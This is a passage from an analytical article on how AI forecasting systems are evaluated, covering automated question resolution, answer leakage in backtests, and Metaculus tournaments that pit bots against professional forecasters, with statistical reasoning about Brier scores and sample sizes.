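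The expert's audit of 100 randomly chosen questions found four errors. The system had recorded one yes that should have been no, recorded one no that should have been yes, and answered two questions that it should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

They estimate that about 4% of questions need annulling, compared with about 8% historically at Metaculus, and present this as better than a leading human-run platform. But the estimate comes from three annulled questions out of 100, and its interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so it does not rule out Metaculus's rate. One of the three was bad luck, because a US government shutdown stopped the data collection. It is safer to conclude that the questions are about as good as Metaculus's, which is still impressive given that no person edited them.

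The system's weaker point is that it rarely annuls questions. It annulled 0.3% of them, though the audit suggests it should have annulled 3% or 4%. All five annulments came from the tiebreaker, which handled only disputed questions. Gemini 3 Pro tended to accept a search snippet without checking that the rules allowed the source. One question was about whether the US transport department would list certain road-safety grants on a web page during the autumn. Gemini checked the page in January, found a "last updated" date within that period and gave an answer. Opus, depending on its prompt, either found archived copies of the page from the right months or concluded that it couldn't verify the answer.

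Two kinds of question were hardest to settle. Some require searching a database, such as whether the US Treasury added five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents got that question wrong because they found no report of the additions. Others require proof that something obscure did not happen, such as the EU or Italy publishing a tender for an extension to an undersea cable. A lack of news is good evidence that the United States has not attacked Greenland, because everyone would hear about an attack, but it is much weaker evidence that no cable tender was published.

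Other tests of automated resolution fit this pattern:

| Questions | Result |
|---|---|
| Sports results | 99.7% correct |
| Sub-questions on news topics | 96.9% correct on yes or no |
| FutureSearch's questions | about 95% correct |
| Disputed Polymarket markets | 71% to 90% agreement with the final ruling |

The sports figure is from a study by the company Chainlink Labs, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites with a warning that errors are much more common on less straightforward questions. The second row is from *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), which checked about 20 answers for each of eight question-writing models. The last is from Wen and his co-authors, who tested five models on 259 markets. Those markets are the hardest cases by design, and holders of a cryptocurrency vote on which answer counts as correct. In the suit case, many traders thought the chosen answer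 was wrong.

Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, later cleaned up the 1,499 questions for reuse. They dropped 82 because the rules were ambiguous, the recorded answer might be wrong, the timing was misleading, or someone could have known the outcome before the question was asked. FutureSearch has continued the work and had a newer set of 2,386 resolved questions by November 2026 (FutureSearch, 2026).

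### Whether better forecasters score better

A question set full of vague or random questions would give good and bad forecasters similar scores. Bosse and colleagues therefore ran models of different strength on all 1,499 questions:

| Forecasting model | Research by | Brier score | Calibration error | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 | 0.013 | 0.085 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
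| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 | 0.015 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.022 | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 | 0.026 | 0.054 |

All five models beat the 0.21 score that comes from answering 29% every time. Newer models beat older ones, and large models beat their smaller siblings. The ranking was also stable. Bosse and colleagues randomly redrew the question set 10,000 times, and Gemini 3 Pro came first every time.

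Gemini 3 Pro was both the best forecaster and the model behind the three main resolvers. If it misread a question the same way when forecasting and resolving, the misreading would count as a good forecast. The audit of 100 found two wrong yes-or-no answers, so this probably can't explain its lead of 0.015 over GPT-5, but an operator would do better to use different models for forecasting and resolving.

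A forecaster could also exploit a pattern in the set without much research. When a large institution had announced a plan and the question was whether it would happen within three months, the answer was almost always no.

Bosse and colleagues used the questions to test a forecasting method. For 500 of them, an agent wrote three to five sub-questions, GPT-5 researched and forecast each one, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results in its final answer. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and the method with sub-questions did better in 94.4% of random redraws, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The sub-question research also happened two days later, so it may have picked up fresher news. The gain came entirely from lower calibration error, which fell from 0.026 to 0.008, while refinement got slightly worse, from 0.091 to 0.083. The sub-questions therefore seem to have made the probabilities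 more realistic without helping the model tell likely events from unlikely ones.

### Templates and old news

The older way to automate questions is to fill in a template from a data series. Karger and colleagues write ForecastBench's data-series questions this way, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will be at least 10% higher than this month's by a given date. Because the database that will settle the question already exists, a program can look up the answer every night without an agent having to interpret anything.

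Templates can supply a practically unlimited number of forecasting questions. In 2024, Karger and colleagues drew 4,375 template questions from five public sources and could ask each with eight deadlines, from a week to ten years. Pairing questions from the same source added 5.4 million more.

But many of these questions are nearly the same. Of the 4,375, 74% came from one database of political violence and protest, and another 509 were about share prices and similar data from Yahoo Finance. Share prices tend to rise and fall together. If the outcomes of 500 share-price questions had an average correlation of 0.2, the fraction resolving yes would be as uncertain as the fraction from about five independent questions. Asking about one series at all eight deadlines adds even less information than asking about different series.

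Templates are also narrow, since they only cover things that somebody already counts regularly. Metaculus runs a fortnightly bot contest, MiniBench, with about 60 questions that a program writes and resolves. Its first questions drew on public sources such as economic statistics, Google Trends and share prices. Metaculus (2026) expects the results to be "slightly noisier" than those of its main tournament, and its *MiniBench* page lists reduced diversity among the drawbacks of automation.

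A third method writes questions from news articles. A model reads a report of an event and writes a question that the report answers, so no separate step is needed to resolve it. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) produced the training questions for OpenForecaster this way in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They generated 744,963 draft questions from 248,321 articles, and a second model marked 60% of the drafts invalid, mostly because the article did not clearly settle the question. Further filtering left 52,183 questions, or 7% of the drafts.

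These questions are useful for training, but they carry hints about the future. One example asks who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. The question implies that there will be a new prime minister because it was written from an article reporting one, whereas someone writing in June might have asked whether there would be one at all. Questions written before the event, as in the FutureSearch study, avoid this problem, but the operator has to wait for the answers.

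### When the recorded answer is wrong

An error rate of a few per cent sounds harmless, and for uncertain questions it is. For near-certain forecasts it isn't.

When a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 5%, the event happens 5% of the time, and the expected Brier score is 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475. If the resolver records 2% of answers the wrong way round, it records yes for 98% of the events that happened and 2% of those that did not, or 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.8% of the questions. The measured score becomes 0.068 × 0.95² + 0.932 × 0.05², or about 0.064, which is a third worse even though the forecasts have not changed.

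More generally, for a calibrated forecast p and a share e of reversed answers, the expected measured score is

p(1 − p) + e(1 − 2p)²

The second term is the damage. It is zero at 50% and grows towards either extreme. With e at 2%, which is the rate of reversed answers in the FutureSearch audit, the effect looks like this:

| Calibrated forecast | True expected score | Measured score | Recorded as yes | Share of those that are errors |
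|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 50% | 2% |
| 30% | 0.210 | 0.213 | 30.8% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.048 | 0.064 | 6.8% | 28% |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.029 | 3.0% | 67% |

In the bottom row, two thirds of the apparent surprises are the resolver's mistakes. Someone checking calibration would conclude that events given a 1% chance happen 3% of the time and that the forecaster is badly overconfident.

Wrongly resolved questions can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.3%, and one forecaster gives 0.3% while another gives 3%. If every question is resolved correctly, the first has the better expected Brier score, 0.0030 against 0.0037 (lower is better). If 2% of answers are reversed, the second has the better score, 0.0224 against 0.0228. Tuning a system on such scores would therefore teach it to avoid very low probabilities, even when they are right.

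A partial remedy is to have a person recheck only the surprising answers. Out of 1,000 questions forecast at 5%, the resolver in this example would record yes for 68. Rechecking those at 13 minutes each would take about 15 hours, compared with 217 hours for all 1,000, and would correct the 19 that are false. One real event would still be wrongly recorded as no.

This works only if the errors go both ways. The sanctions-list mistake went one way because the agents took a lack of reports to mean no, which is probably the more common failure for obscure events. If the resolver misses half of the events that happen and makes no other errors, only 25 of the 1,000 questions count as yes. The calibrated forecaster then seems to exaggerate the risk, and the measured Brier score falls to 0.025, better than the true 0.0475. Rechecking the questions recorded as yes would reveal no errors. Rechecking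 a random sample of 100 recorded as no would turn up two or three missed events, enough to notice the problem but not to measure it well.

To support a claim that an automated forecaster is reliable when it gives probabilities of 1% or 2%, the resolver's error rate must be well below 1% on the same kind of question. Resolvers may meet that standard for sports results, but the FutureSearch audit is far too small to show that they meet it for news questions.

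### Missing questions

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that a question's source determines which events it can be about. Four fifths of FutureSearch's seeds were news articles, and Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that this favours current affairs over science and technology. Regulation was the largest topic, at 22.5% of the questions. An event that no journalist covers is unlikely to inspire a question, and if one is written, the resolver may not find the answer.

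By design, the resolvability check discards questions about matters with no public record. For example, whether a firm's supplier will miss a delivery in March is easy to define, but it can be settled only from the firm's own records. A firm could give the agents access to those records, and most of the method would still work, but its accuracy on public news questions would be only indirect evidence of its accuracy on deliveries.

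The hardest questions to cover are those that a decision-maker cares about but cannot define precisely. The FutureSearch instructions suggest replacing the vague event with a measurable part of it. For instance, instead of asking whether China and Taiwan will go to war, one can ask whether either will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. That question has a clear answer, but it would resolve no if there were a long naval blockade without missiles, which would still worry an importer in Taipei.

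Small differences in wording can also change a question's answer. Dai and colleagues had eight models write sub-questions for the same 293 Polymarket questions. Among pairs of sub-questions with very similar text, 24% got opposite answers. After the Louvre jewel theft, one model's sub-question was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The market moved in response to the arrests, four days before the charges.

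They also measured how much the market price moved when each sub-question's answer became known. Between 86% and 95% of the sub-questions were resolvable, but few were informative. The answers to those from the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, coincided with an average price change worth 0.016 bits of information, compared with 0.007 for a randomly chosen hour and 0.129 for the best hour in hindsight. Some newer models may do better, but resolvable questions are much easier to write than informative ones.

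Bosse and colleagues also told their agents to aim for questions with a probability between 30% and 70%, and to prioritize a well-formed question over faithfulness to the original idea. That makes sense for comparing forecasters, but a client who needs to know whether a river will rise above a particular flood wall cannot use a forecast for a different height, chosen because the outcome there is most uncertain. Many of the questions people would bring to a cheap service are also about unlikely events, or about years rather than weeks. In *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), FutureSearch says its next question sets will have longer horizons and more extreme probabilities. Wrong answers in the records do the most damage on such questions.

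## Tests on questions already settled

Waiting for answers is the slowest part of testing a forecaster. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected questions from five forecasting platforms, and these took 42 days on average to settle. At that rate, a developer who tested 20 changes one after another, waiting for the results of each, would need more than two years.

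A backtest avoids the wait for outcomes by using questions that have already settled. The builder limits the forecaster to information from before some past date, has it forecast what happened next, and can score thousands of forecasts in a day. The danger is leakage, in which the model learns the outcome from its training data or search results and gets a high score that looks like forecasting skill.

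### How answers leak

Model developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends, and careful backtests use only questions that settled later. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that these dates are approximate. OpenAI lists October 2023 as the cutoff for one version of GPT-4o. The researchers asked this version when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. After they added a line to its instructions giving November 2023 as the cutoff, it correctly answered that the two met in San Francisco on 15 November. It may have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing the meeting in October.

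The release date is a safer limit, since a developer can't train a model on events that come after its release. But that leaves few settled questions for a new model, and new models are the ones people most want to test.

Search is harder to control. Search engines let users restrict results by date, but the dates are often wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated January but highlighted the prize.

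Publishers also edit old pages. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) asked a search service about shares in the fashion company Tapestry, with a cutoff of 21 July 2024. The service returned a share price from July 2025, taken from a live display on the page. A search about the chess player Arjun Erigaisi, with the same cutoff, returned a Wikipedia page that included a 2025 tournament.

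Even when a search returns only correctly dated pages, their order can reveal later events, because today's search engine ranks them. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results gave prominence to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Removing every page that mentions later events doesn't fix the ranking. It also distorts the test by removing old articles that pointed to the wrong outcome and were later corrected, though they would have misled a forecaster at the time.

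The choice of questions can also give answers away. Suppose a tester in 2025 includes a settled question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have settled by 2025 only if she had died, and a model that has the current date can work out that the answer is no. Similarly, if a question about whether something will happen before a distant deadline has settled early, the event almost certainly happened. At least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset from Halawi and colleagues had settled early, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another benchmark the share was at least 10%.

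Questions written from news reports, like OpenForecaster's, also contain hints about their answers. Daily Oracle, a benchmark built this way, includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues judged that more than 90% of its questions were too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, and found that even weak classifiers could get over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right.

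### Telling a model to forget

A tester short of questions might use events from before a model's knowledge cutoff and tell the model to ignore what it learned about them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, instructing nine models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. They used 477 settled Metaculus questions, of which 201 had settled before the earliest of the models' cutoffs and 276 after the latest.

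The models averaged a Brier score of 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two groups. Difficulty doesn't explain the rest, since Metaculus users did about equally well on both groups. Their forecasts from each question's first two weeks scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones.

Comparing two of the models gives a cleaner check. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data ran to about the end of 2024, while GPT-5.1's stopped in September. DeepSeek did better on questions from the last quarter of 2024, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that neither could have seen.

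The instruction worked best on obscure topics. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, where the outcomes appear many times in the training data. Models trained to reason at length had a larger remaining gap (0.086) than other models (0.064).

Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the problem, since over 98% of them didn't mention later events. In one of the more obvious leaks, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited votes by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments that took place after the date it was told to stop at. But most of the advantage from knowing later events appeared only in the probabilities. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also had mixed results with such instructions on three other kinds of information.

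### Two results from 2024

Halawi and colleagues built one of the first complete automated forecasters to approach a human crowd's accuracy in a backtest. Their system split each question into sub-questions, searched news archives, had GPT-3.5 rate and summarise the articles, and combined several forecasts after dropping the extremes. They also trained one of the models on past answers that had beaten the crowd.

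The system forecast 914 questions at up to five dates each. All of them opened after 1 June 2023, later than the models' cutoffs. The dates were spaced by each question's official deadline instead of the day it settled, because questions that settle early usually settle yes. The system scored 0.179 (lower is better), compared with 0.149 for the platforms' crowd forecasts. GPT-4 without search scored 0.208, so search and training closed about half the gap to the crowd.

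The system did beat the crowd on 22% of the forecasts, scoring 0.240 against 0.247. These were early forecasts where the crowd's estimate was between 30% and 70% and the search had found at least five articles. Both scores are barely better than the 0.25 baseline, and an operator couldn't apply the rule to questions that no crowd has considered. A plain average of the system and the crowd is more useful. It scored 0.146 on the full set, slightly better than the crowd alone.

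In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, made the much stronger claim that its forecasting bot was superhuman. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) described the bot, FiveThirtyNine, which ran on GPT-4o and answered in seconds. On 177 settled Metaculus questions, it was 87.7% accurate, compared with 87.0% for the site's crowd. The Center reasoned that crowds are mostly superhuman, so a bot that matches one is too.

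The Brier scores were less favorable to the bot. Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives 0.0999 for the bot's raw forecasts and 0.0952 for the crowd. The bot beat the crowd only after recalibration, a correction fitted to a forecaster's past errors, which brought its score to 0.0934. The Center did not recalibrate the crowd's forecasts. The lead of 0.0018 adds up to 0.32 over 177 questions. The bot could have gained more than that by finding the answers to two questions that it would otherwise have put at 50%.

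It could easily have found them, because the Center had relied on a search engine's date filter. In *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the discussion of the claim on the forum LessWrong, one reader searched Google for the Center's own example, whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024, and limited the results to pages from before October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from 19 April 2024. The hidden date in the page's code, which the bot's software checked, was also from 2022.

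Danny Halawi then ran the bot's code on 324 other questions that opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd scored 0.141, which puts the bot about halfway between the crowd and someone who answers 50% every time. Halawi also found that GPT-4o could name Mike Johnson as the new Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Johnson took the post in late October 2023, around the supposed end of the model's training data, and Metaculus had a question about the change.

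Nobody has measured how much each leak contributed to the original result, and some of that result may be luck. Halawi's rerun was also informal. Still, the rerun's deficit of 0.054 on nearly twice as many questions is far stronger evidence than the original lead of 0.0018.

### The AIA Forecaster

In November 2025, Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of an investment firm, made the most careful claim of parity based on a backtest. In its system, the AIA Forecaster, ten agents search in rounds and forecast each question independently, and a supervising model runs further searches to settle their disagreements. The system uses the supervising model's revised forecast if that model is highly confident in it, and otherwise uses the average of the ten. Because the models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, a final step recalibrates the result by moving it further away.

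Alur and colleagues tested it on two versions of the ForecastBench questions that superforecasters had answered. They also built a harder set from 322 actively traded prediction markets on politics, economics and technology, asking about each at five dates:

| Question set | Questions | AIA Forecaster | Superforecasters | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, original | 498 | 0.1076 | 0.1110 | – |
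| ForecastBench, updated | 602 | 0.1099 | 0.1152 | – |
| Market questions within the original | 76 | 0.0753 | 0.0740 | 0.0965 |
| Actively traded markets | 1,610 | 0.1258 | – | 0.1106 |

None of the differences between the system and the superforecasters is statistically significant. Unlike the Center for AI Safety, Alur and colleagues also tried recalibrating the human forecasts. The system still did better than the superforecasters, even with the setting that worked best for the superforecasters.

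They also measured what each part of the design added on the original 498 questions. A single run scored 0.1182 and the average of ten runs scored 0.1140. The supervisor improved that to 0.1125, and recalibration improved it further to 0.1076. Two simpler supervisors did worse than plain averaging. One that reasoned over the ten forecasts without searching scored 0.1168, and one that picked the best of the ten scored 0.1191. The models gave too much weight to outliers, so the full supervisor's gain seems to come from its extra searches.

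### Leakage in the AIA test

Alur and colleagues used a language model to check 4,411 search results for leaks, meaning information from after the cutoff. It flagged 236. They then checked a sample of 502 results by hand. Only about one flag in five was correct, and the model had missed 9 of the 25 real leaks. From these rates they estimate that 1.65% of all results contained leaks.

That share is small, but a forecast can draw on many results. If each result had an independent 1.65% chance of leaking, a forecast that used 30 results would have a 39% chance of including at least one leak. Leaks probably cluster on certain subjects, such as share prices and chess ratings, so fewer forecasts would be affected.

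To estimate the effect of leaks, the researchers removed everything the checker had flagged, which changed the score before the supervisor and recalibration steps from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Assuming instead a 50% forecast on every question with five or more flags raised it to 0.1166. The system's lead over the superforecasters was 0.0034, so the leaks the checker could detect don't account for it. However, the checker looked for statements about later events, and would not detect a search engine ranking articles whose predictions proved right first. Many of the questions also settled before OpenAI released o3, the model behind the system, in April 2025, so they fail the release-date test even though they came after o3's stated cutoff.

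In the same report, leaked information clearly produced a false winner. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0.1076 on the actively traded markets, better than every other model and the market price. Alur and colleagues called the result a mirage because they found that 17% of the model's news queries had returned leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions.

### Searches and market prices

On the 76 questions from prediction markets, Alur and colleagues ran the system with and without search, and with and without the market price. They blocked the main market websites so that it couldn't look the price up:

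| | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| **Without search** | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| **With search** | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The market price alone scored 0.096. A model given the price but no search did worse than that. With search, the system did better than the price alone, whether or not it was given the price. Its score of 0.075, close to the superforecasters' 0.074, appears to be from forecasts that used the price, so 0.085 is the better guide to questions that no market covers. All of these figures are rough because there were only 76 questions.

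Search mattered less on the full set of 498 questions, where the best setup scored 0.114 and forecasting without search scored 0.123. Searching in rounds beat a fixed list of queries with both search services tested.

The results were different in a live test, which rules out leakage because nobody knows the answers yet. On seven nights in August 2025, Alur and colleagues sampled 250 open prediction-market questions and recorded the system's forecasts without showing it the market price. By 26 August, 64 of the markets had closed. On those, the system scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111, a difference that could easily be chance. Without search, the system scored 0.361, about what it would get by putting 60% on the wrong answer every time.

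Search probably mattered so much more on the live questions because o3's training data ended in May 2024, more than a year before those questions but only about two months before the ForecastBench ones. A backtest on questions from shortly after a model's training cutoff can make search look almost unnecessary.

The researchers could only compare the system's 1,750 forecasts on open markets with current prices. The average squared difference was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without. With search, the typical gap was about 23 percentage points, so the system was not just reproducing the price.

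This independence is useful if the system's errors differ from the market's. On the actively traded markets, Alur and colleagues found that the mix with the lowest Brier score gave the price a weight of 0.67 and the system's forecast 0.33, so a price of 40% and a forecast of 70% combine to about 50%. The mix scored 0.106, against 0.111 for the price and 0.126 for the system. On the 76 ForecastBench markets, the system got most of the weight, and mixing in the price did not help. Halawi and colleagues had found the same kind of gain from averaging their weaker system with a human crowd.

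### Questions grouped by training cutoff

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tried to separate forecasting from recall on a larger scale. They sampled 3,000 settled Polymarket questions, half from before 2025 and half from after June 2025, and gave six models only the questions, with no search access.

On the later questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always answering with the overall share of yes outcomes would have scored 0.216. The newer Claude models were no better than the older ones, and Opus 4.6 was 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1. One of two small Qwen models did about as well as the constant answer, and the other did worse.

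If the models had remembered outcomes, they should have done much better on the earlier questions, but all four Claude models did slightly worse on them, with scores from 0.196 to 0.220. This result supports backtests less than it appears to, because Li, Li and Cong divided the questions at the earliest cutoff among the Claude models. Three of the four have listed cutoffs after June 2025, and Sonnet 4.6's is January 2026. Only Opus 4.1 had later questions that all came after its cutoff, yet it scored best on them.

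The subject matter may explain why Li, Wang and colleagues found a sharp jump at the cutoff and this study did not. Metaculus tournament questions cover prominent events, while much of Polymarket is about sport and prices that leave little trace in training data. The Polymarket results support this explanation, since the Claude models did at least as well on heavily traded markets as on quiet ones for the earlier questions, but worse for the later ones. The average correlation between the models' errors also rose from 0.42 to 0.62, which would reduce the benefit of averaging their forecasts. These results provide little evidence about forecasters that search.

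### A comparison with experts

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024, giving them up to 30 news summaries per question. Lu collected the news for 334 questions afterwards, using a date filter, and for the other 130 on the day each question opened, which ruled out later news. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.135 on the first group and 0.138 on the second. The similar scores suggest that relying on a date filter had little effect on the results, at least for short summaries from a news service.

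Lu's headline result, that experts did far better than o3, compares the experts' median score of 0.0225 with o3's mean score of 0.135. The experts' median means that on half the questions they put at least 85% on what happened. Their mean was 0.157, which is higher because it counts how badly their worst forecasts went.

The experts' mean score looks slightly worse than o3's, but they answered only 157 questions, and their standard error was 0.019. In the 130-question group, the experts averaged 0.122 over the 41 questions they answered, while the best model, o3-pro, averaged 0.131 over all 130. The study therefore does not show a large gap in either direction. It also does not show that o3 had passed the human crowd, because the crowd's score of 0.149 came from a different set of questions, used by Halawi and colleagues.

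### Choosing between designs

Backtests are most reliable for comparing two versions of a forecaster on the same questions with the same information, because both versions have access to any leaked answers and face equally hard questions. Lu, for example, kept the news constant and compared asking directly for a probability with asking for a scene in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome. The scene worsened o3's score from 0.135 to 0.199, and it also did worse on the 130 questions with news from the day.

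The comparison is less reliable when the versions do their own searching. Paleka and colleagues point out that some systems may exploit a benchmark's flaw more than others, and gpt-oss-120b did. A version that searches more will tend to find more leaked answers as well as more evidence, so a backtest will probably overstate the value of extra searching unless the pages come from an archive saved before the answers were known.

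Quick tests can mislead even without leakage. Metaculus tuned a prompt to bring a model's forecasts closer to those of its human users, and the tuned prompt beat the original on that measure. But in the live autumn 2025 tournament, the tuned prompt scored 2.76 points per question and the original scored 4.71. Metaculus notes that the builders of several strong systems, including Mantic's and the AIA Forecaster, backtest with strict cutoffs, but builders who don't backtest have also stayed competitive.

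A backtest is much worse at predicting how accurate a system will be next month. The AIA Forecaster's scores ranged from 0.075 to 0.126 depending on the questions, and it was clearly ahead of the market on one set and clearly behind it on another.

The outcomes within one period also depend on shared events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system in September 2024 forecasting the politics and economics of 2025. An honest forecaster would average over both possible winners of the US presidential election. A system that assumes one winner in all its answers has about an even chance of a very high score. Someone who backtests many systems and keeps the best one is therefore likely to pick one that bet on a single outcome and happened to be right.

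Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several periods with different starting dates, so that no single event decides the result. This is hard to do for the newest models, because every period has to fall after the training data ends to avoid leakage. A model released last month has only a few weeks of usable history. To find out how well it forecasts, a builder has to record its forecasts on open questions and wait for the answers.

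## Live contests with human forecasters

In July 2023, Schoenegger and Park entered GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, in a three-month forecasting tournament on Metaculus with 843 human participants. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 was significantly less accurate than the median human forecast and not significantly more accurate than answering 50% every time (*Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, 2023).

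This was a live test, so leakage was impossible. Such contests usually have few questions because people have to answer them too, but unlike backtests, they let a program and people forecast the same question at the same time.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus has run live tournaments for bots since mid-2024, now under the name FutureEval. According to *FutureEval*, the main tournament repeats every four months with $50,000 in prizes. In spring 2026, 173 bots took part. Metaculus released a new question every two hours, day and night, and closed it after 90 minutes. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions and scored the rest.

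Ten pro forecasters answered a random third of the questions, and 99 of those questions counted. The pros had three days for each question. They could see one another's forecasts and discussed them in the comments. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of the three days. Metaculus hid the pros' forecasts from the bots throughout so that no bot could copy them.

The main comparison is between a team of ten pros and a team of ten bots. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. Metaculus picks the ten bots by their scores on questions the pros did not answer. If it picked them by their scores on the shared questions, it would favour bots that had been lucky there, and the team would look better than it was.

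The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ pro team's probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the pros did better. If the pros give an event 80% and it happens, a bot team that gave it 79% scores about −1.25, and one that gave it 65.5% scores about −20. If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses each team's probability for "no" instead.

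The logarithm heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose the pros give an event 20% and the bots give it 5%. If the event does not happen, the bots gain 17 points. If it happens, they lose 139. If the pros' 20% is correct, the bots win four out of five such questions but lose an average of 14 points per question. So the share of questions a team wins is a poor guide to which team is better.

### The scores so far

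The table gives the bot team's average score in each season that had a pro comparison. The last column converts the score into the probability that a bot team would have given to an event that happened, if the pros had given it 80%.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Equivalent when pros say 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 71% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 73% |
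| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 67% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 80% |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December. The interval in the table follows from its p-value of 0.935 for the difference between the teams. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but its interval is wider, so the result is weaker evidence of parity than the score alone suggests.

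The bots fell further behind the professional forecasters over the first four seasons, even though the bots were clearly improving. One simple bot that Metaculus kept running on GPT-4o dropped from 4th place among the bots in the third quarter of 2024 to 82nd of 96 a year later as stronger models arrived. Metaculus offered two explanations for the widening gap. The tournament added numeric and multiple-choice questions in 2025, and the bots were bad at them. The pros had also spent a year learning to work as a team. They had better AI tools by then, but those whom Metaculus asked said that borrowing one another's forecasting habits had helped more.

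Then the gap nearly closed within a year. A change in the mix of questions explains little of this:

| Question type | Second quarter 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.5 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.0 |

If the bots had kept their 2025 score on each question type, the 2026 mix of types would have given them an overall score of about −18.7 instead of −20.0. The other 17 points or so of the improvement came from the bots forecasting better relative to the pros. Each type has few questions (only nine were multiple-choice in spring 2026), so the bots' apparent lead on numeric questions may be luck.

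The pros still had the better forecast on 64% of the spring questions, but they finished only slightly ahead because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The 20% example shows the same effect with the roles reversed.

Individual rankings favour the pros more than the team comparison does, though Metaculus warns that luck also affects them more. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten pros took the top ten places. In spring 2026 they took the top nine, and GreeneiBot2 came tenth. By summer they held the top four places and six of the top ten. The intervals for individual scores overlap. In spring the best pro averaged 25.3 peer points (interval 18.9 to 31.7) and GreeneiBot2 averaged 20.5 (14.4 to 26.5).

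The pros beat the bots individually but barely beat them as a team, probably because the pros could see one another's forecasts and had already adjusted to them. Taking the median of ten forecasts therefore helped them less than it helped ten separately built bots. GreeneiBot2's spring rivals also differed in how reliably they answered questions. Preseen-Chestnut had the fifth-highest average in the combined ranking but finished 15th, because the ranking adds up points and it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. A service that forecasts unattended would need to avoid such gaps.

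### How many questions a verdict takes

The spring interval was −1.25 ± 3.62. It narrows with the square root of the number of questions, so to show that a gap of 1.25 points is real, Metaculus would need an interval of about ±1.25, and therefore

99 × (3.62 ÷ 1.25)² ≈ 830 questions

Even a contest of 830 questions would find a significant difference only about half the time if the true gap were exactly 1.25, because the measured gap would be as likely to fall below 1.25 as above it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, Metaculus would need about 1,700 questions. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, 830 questions would take nearly three years and 1,700 almost six. For the longer contest, ten pros would have to make 17,000 forecasts in total, and the bots would change greatly before it ended.

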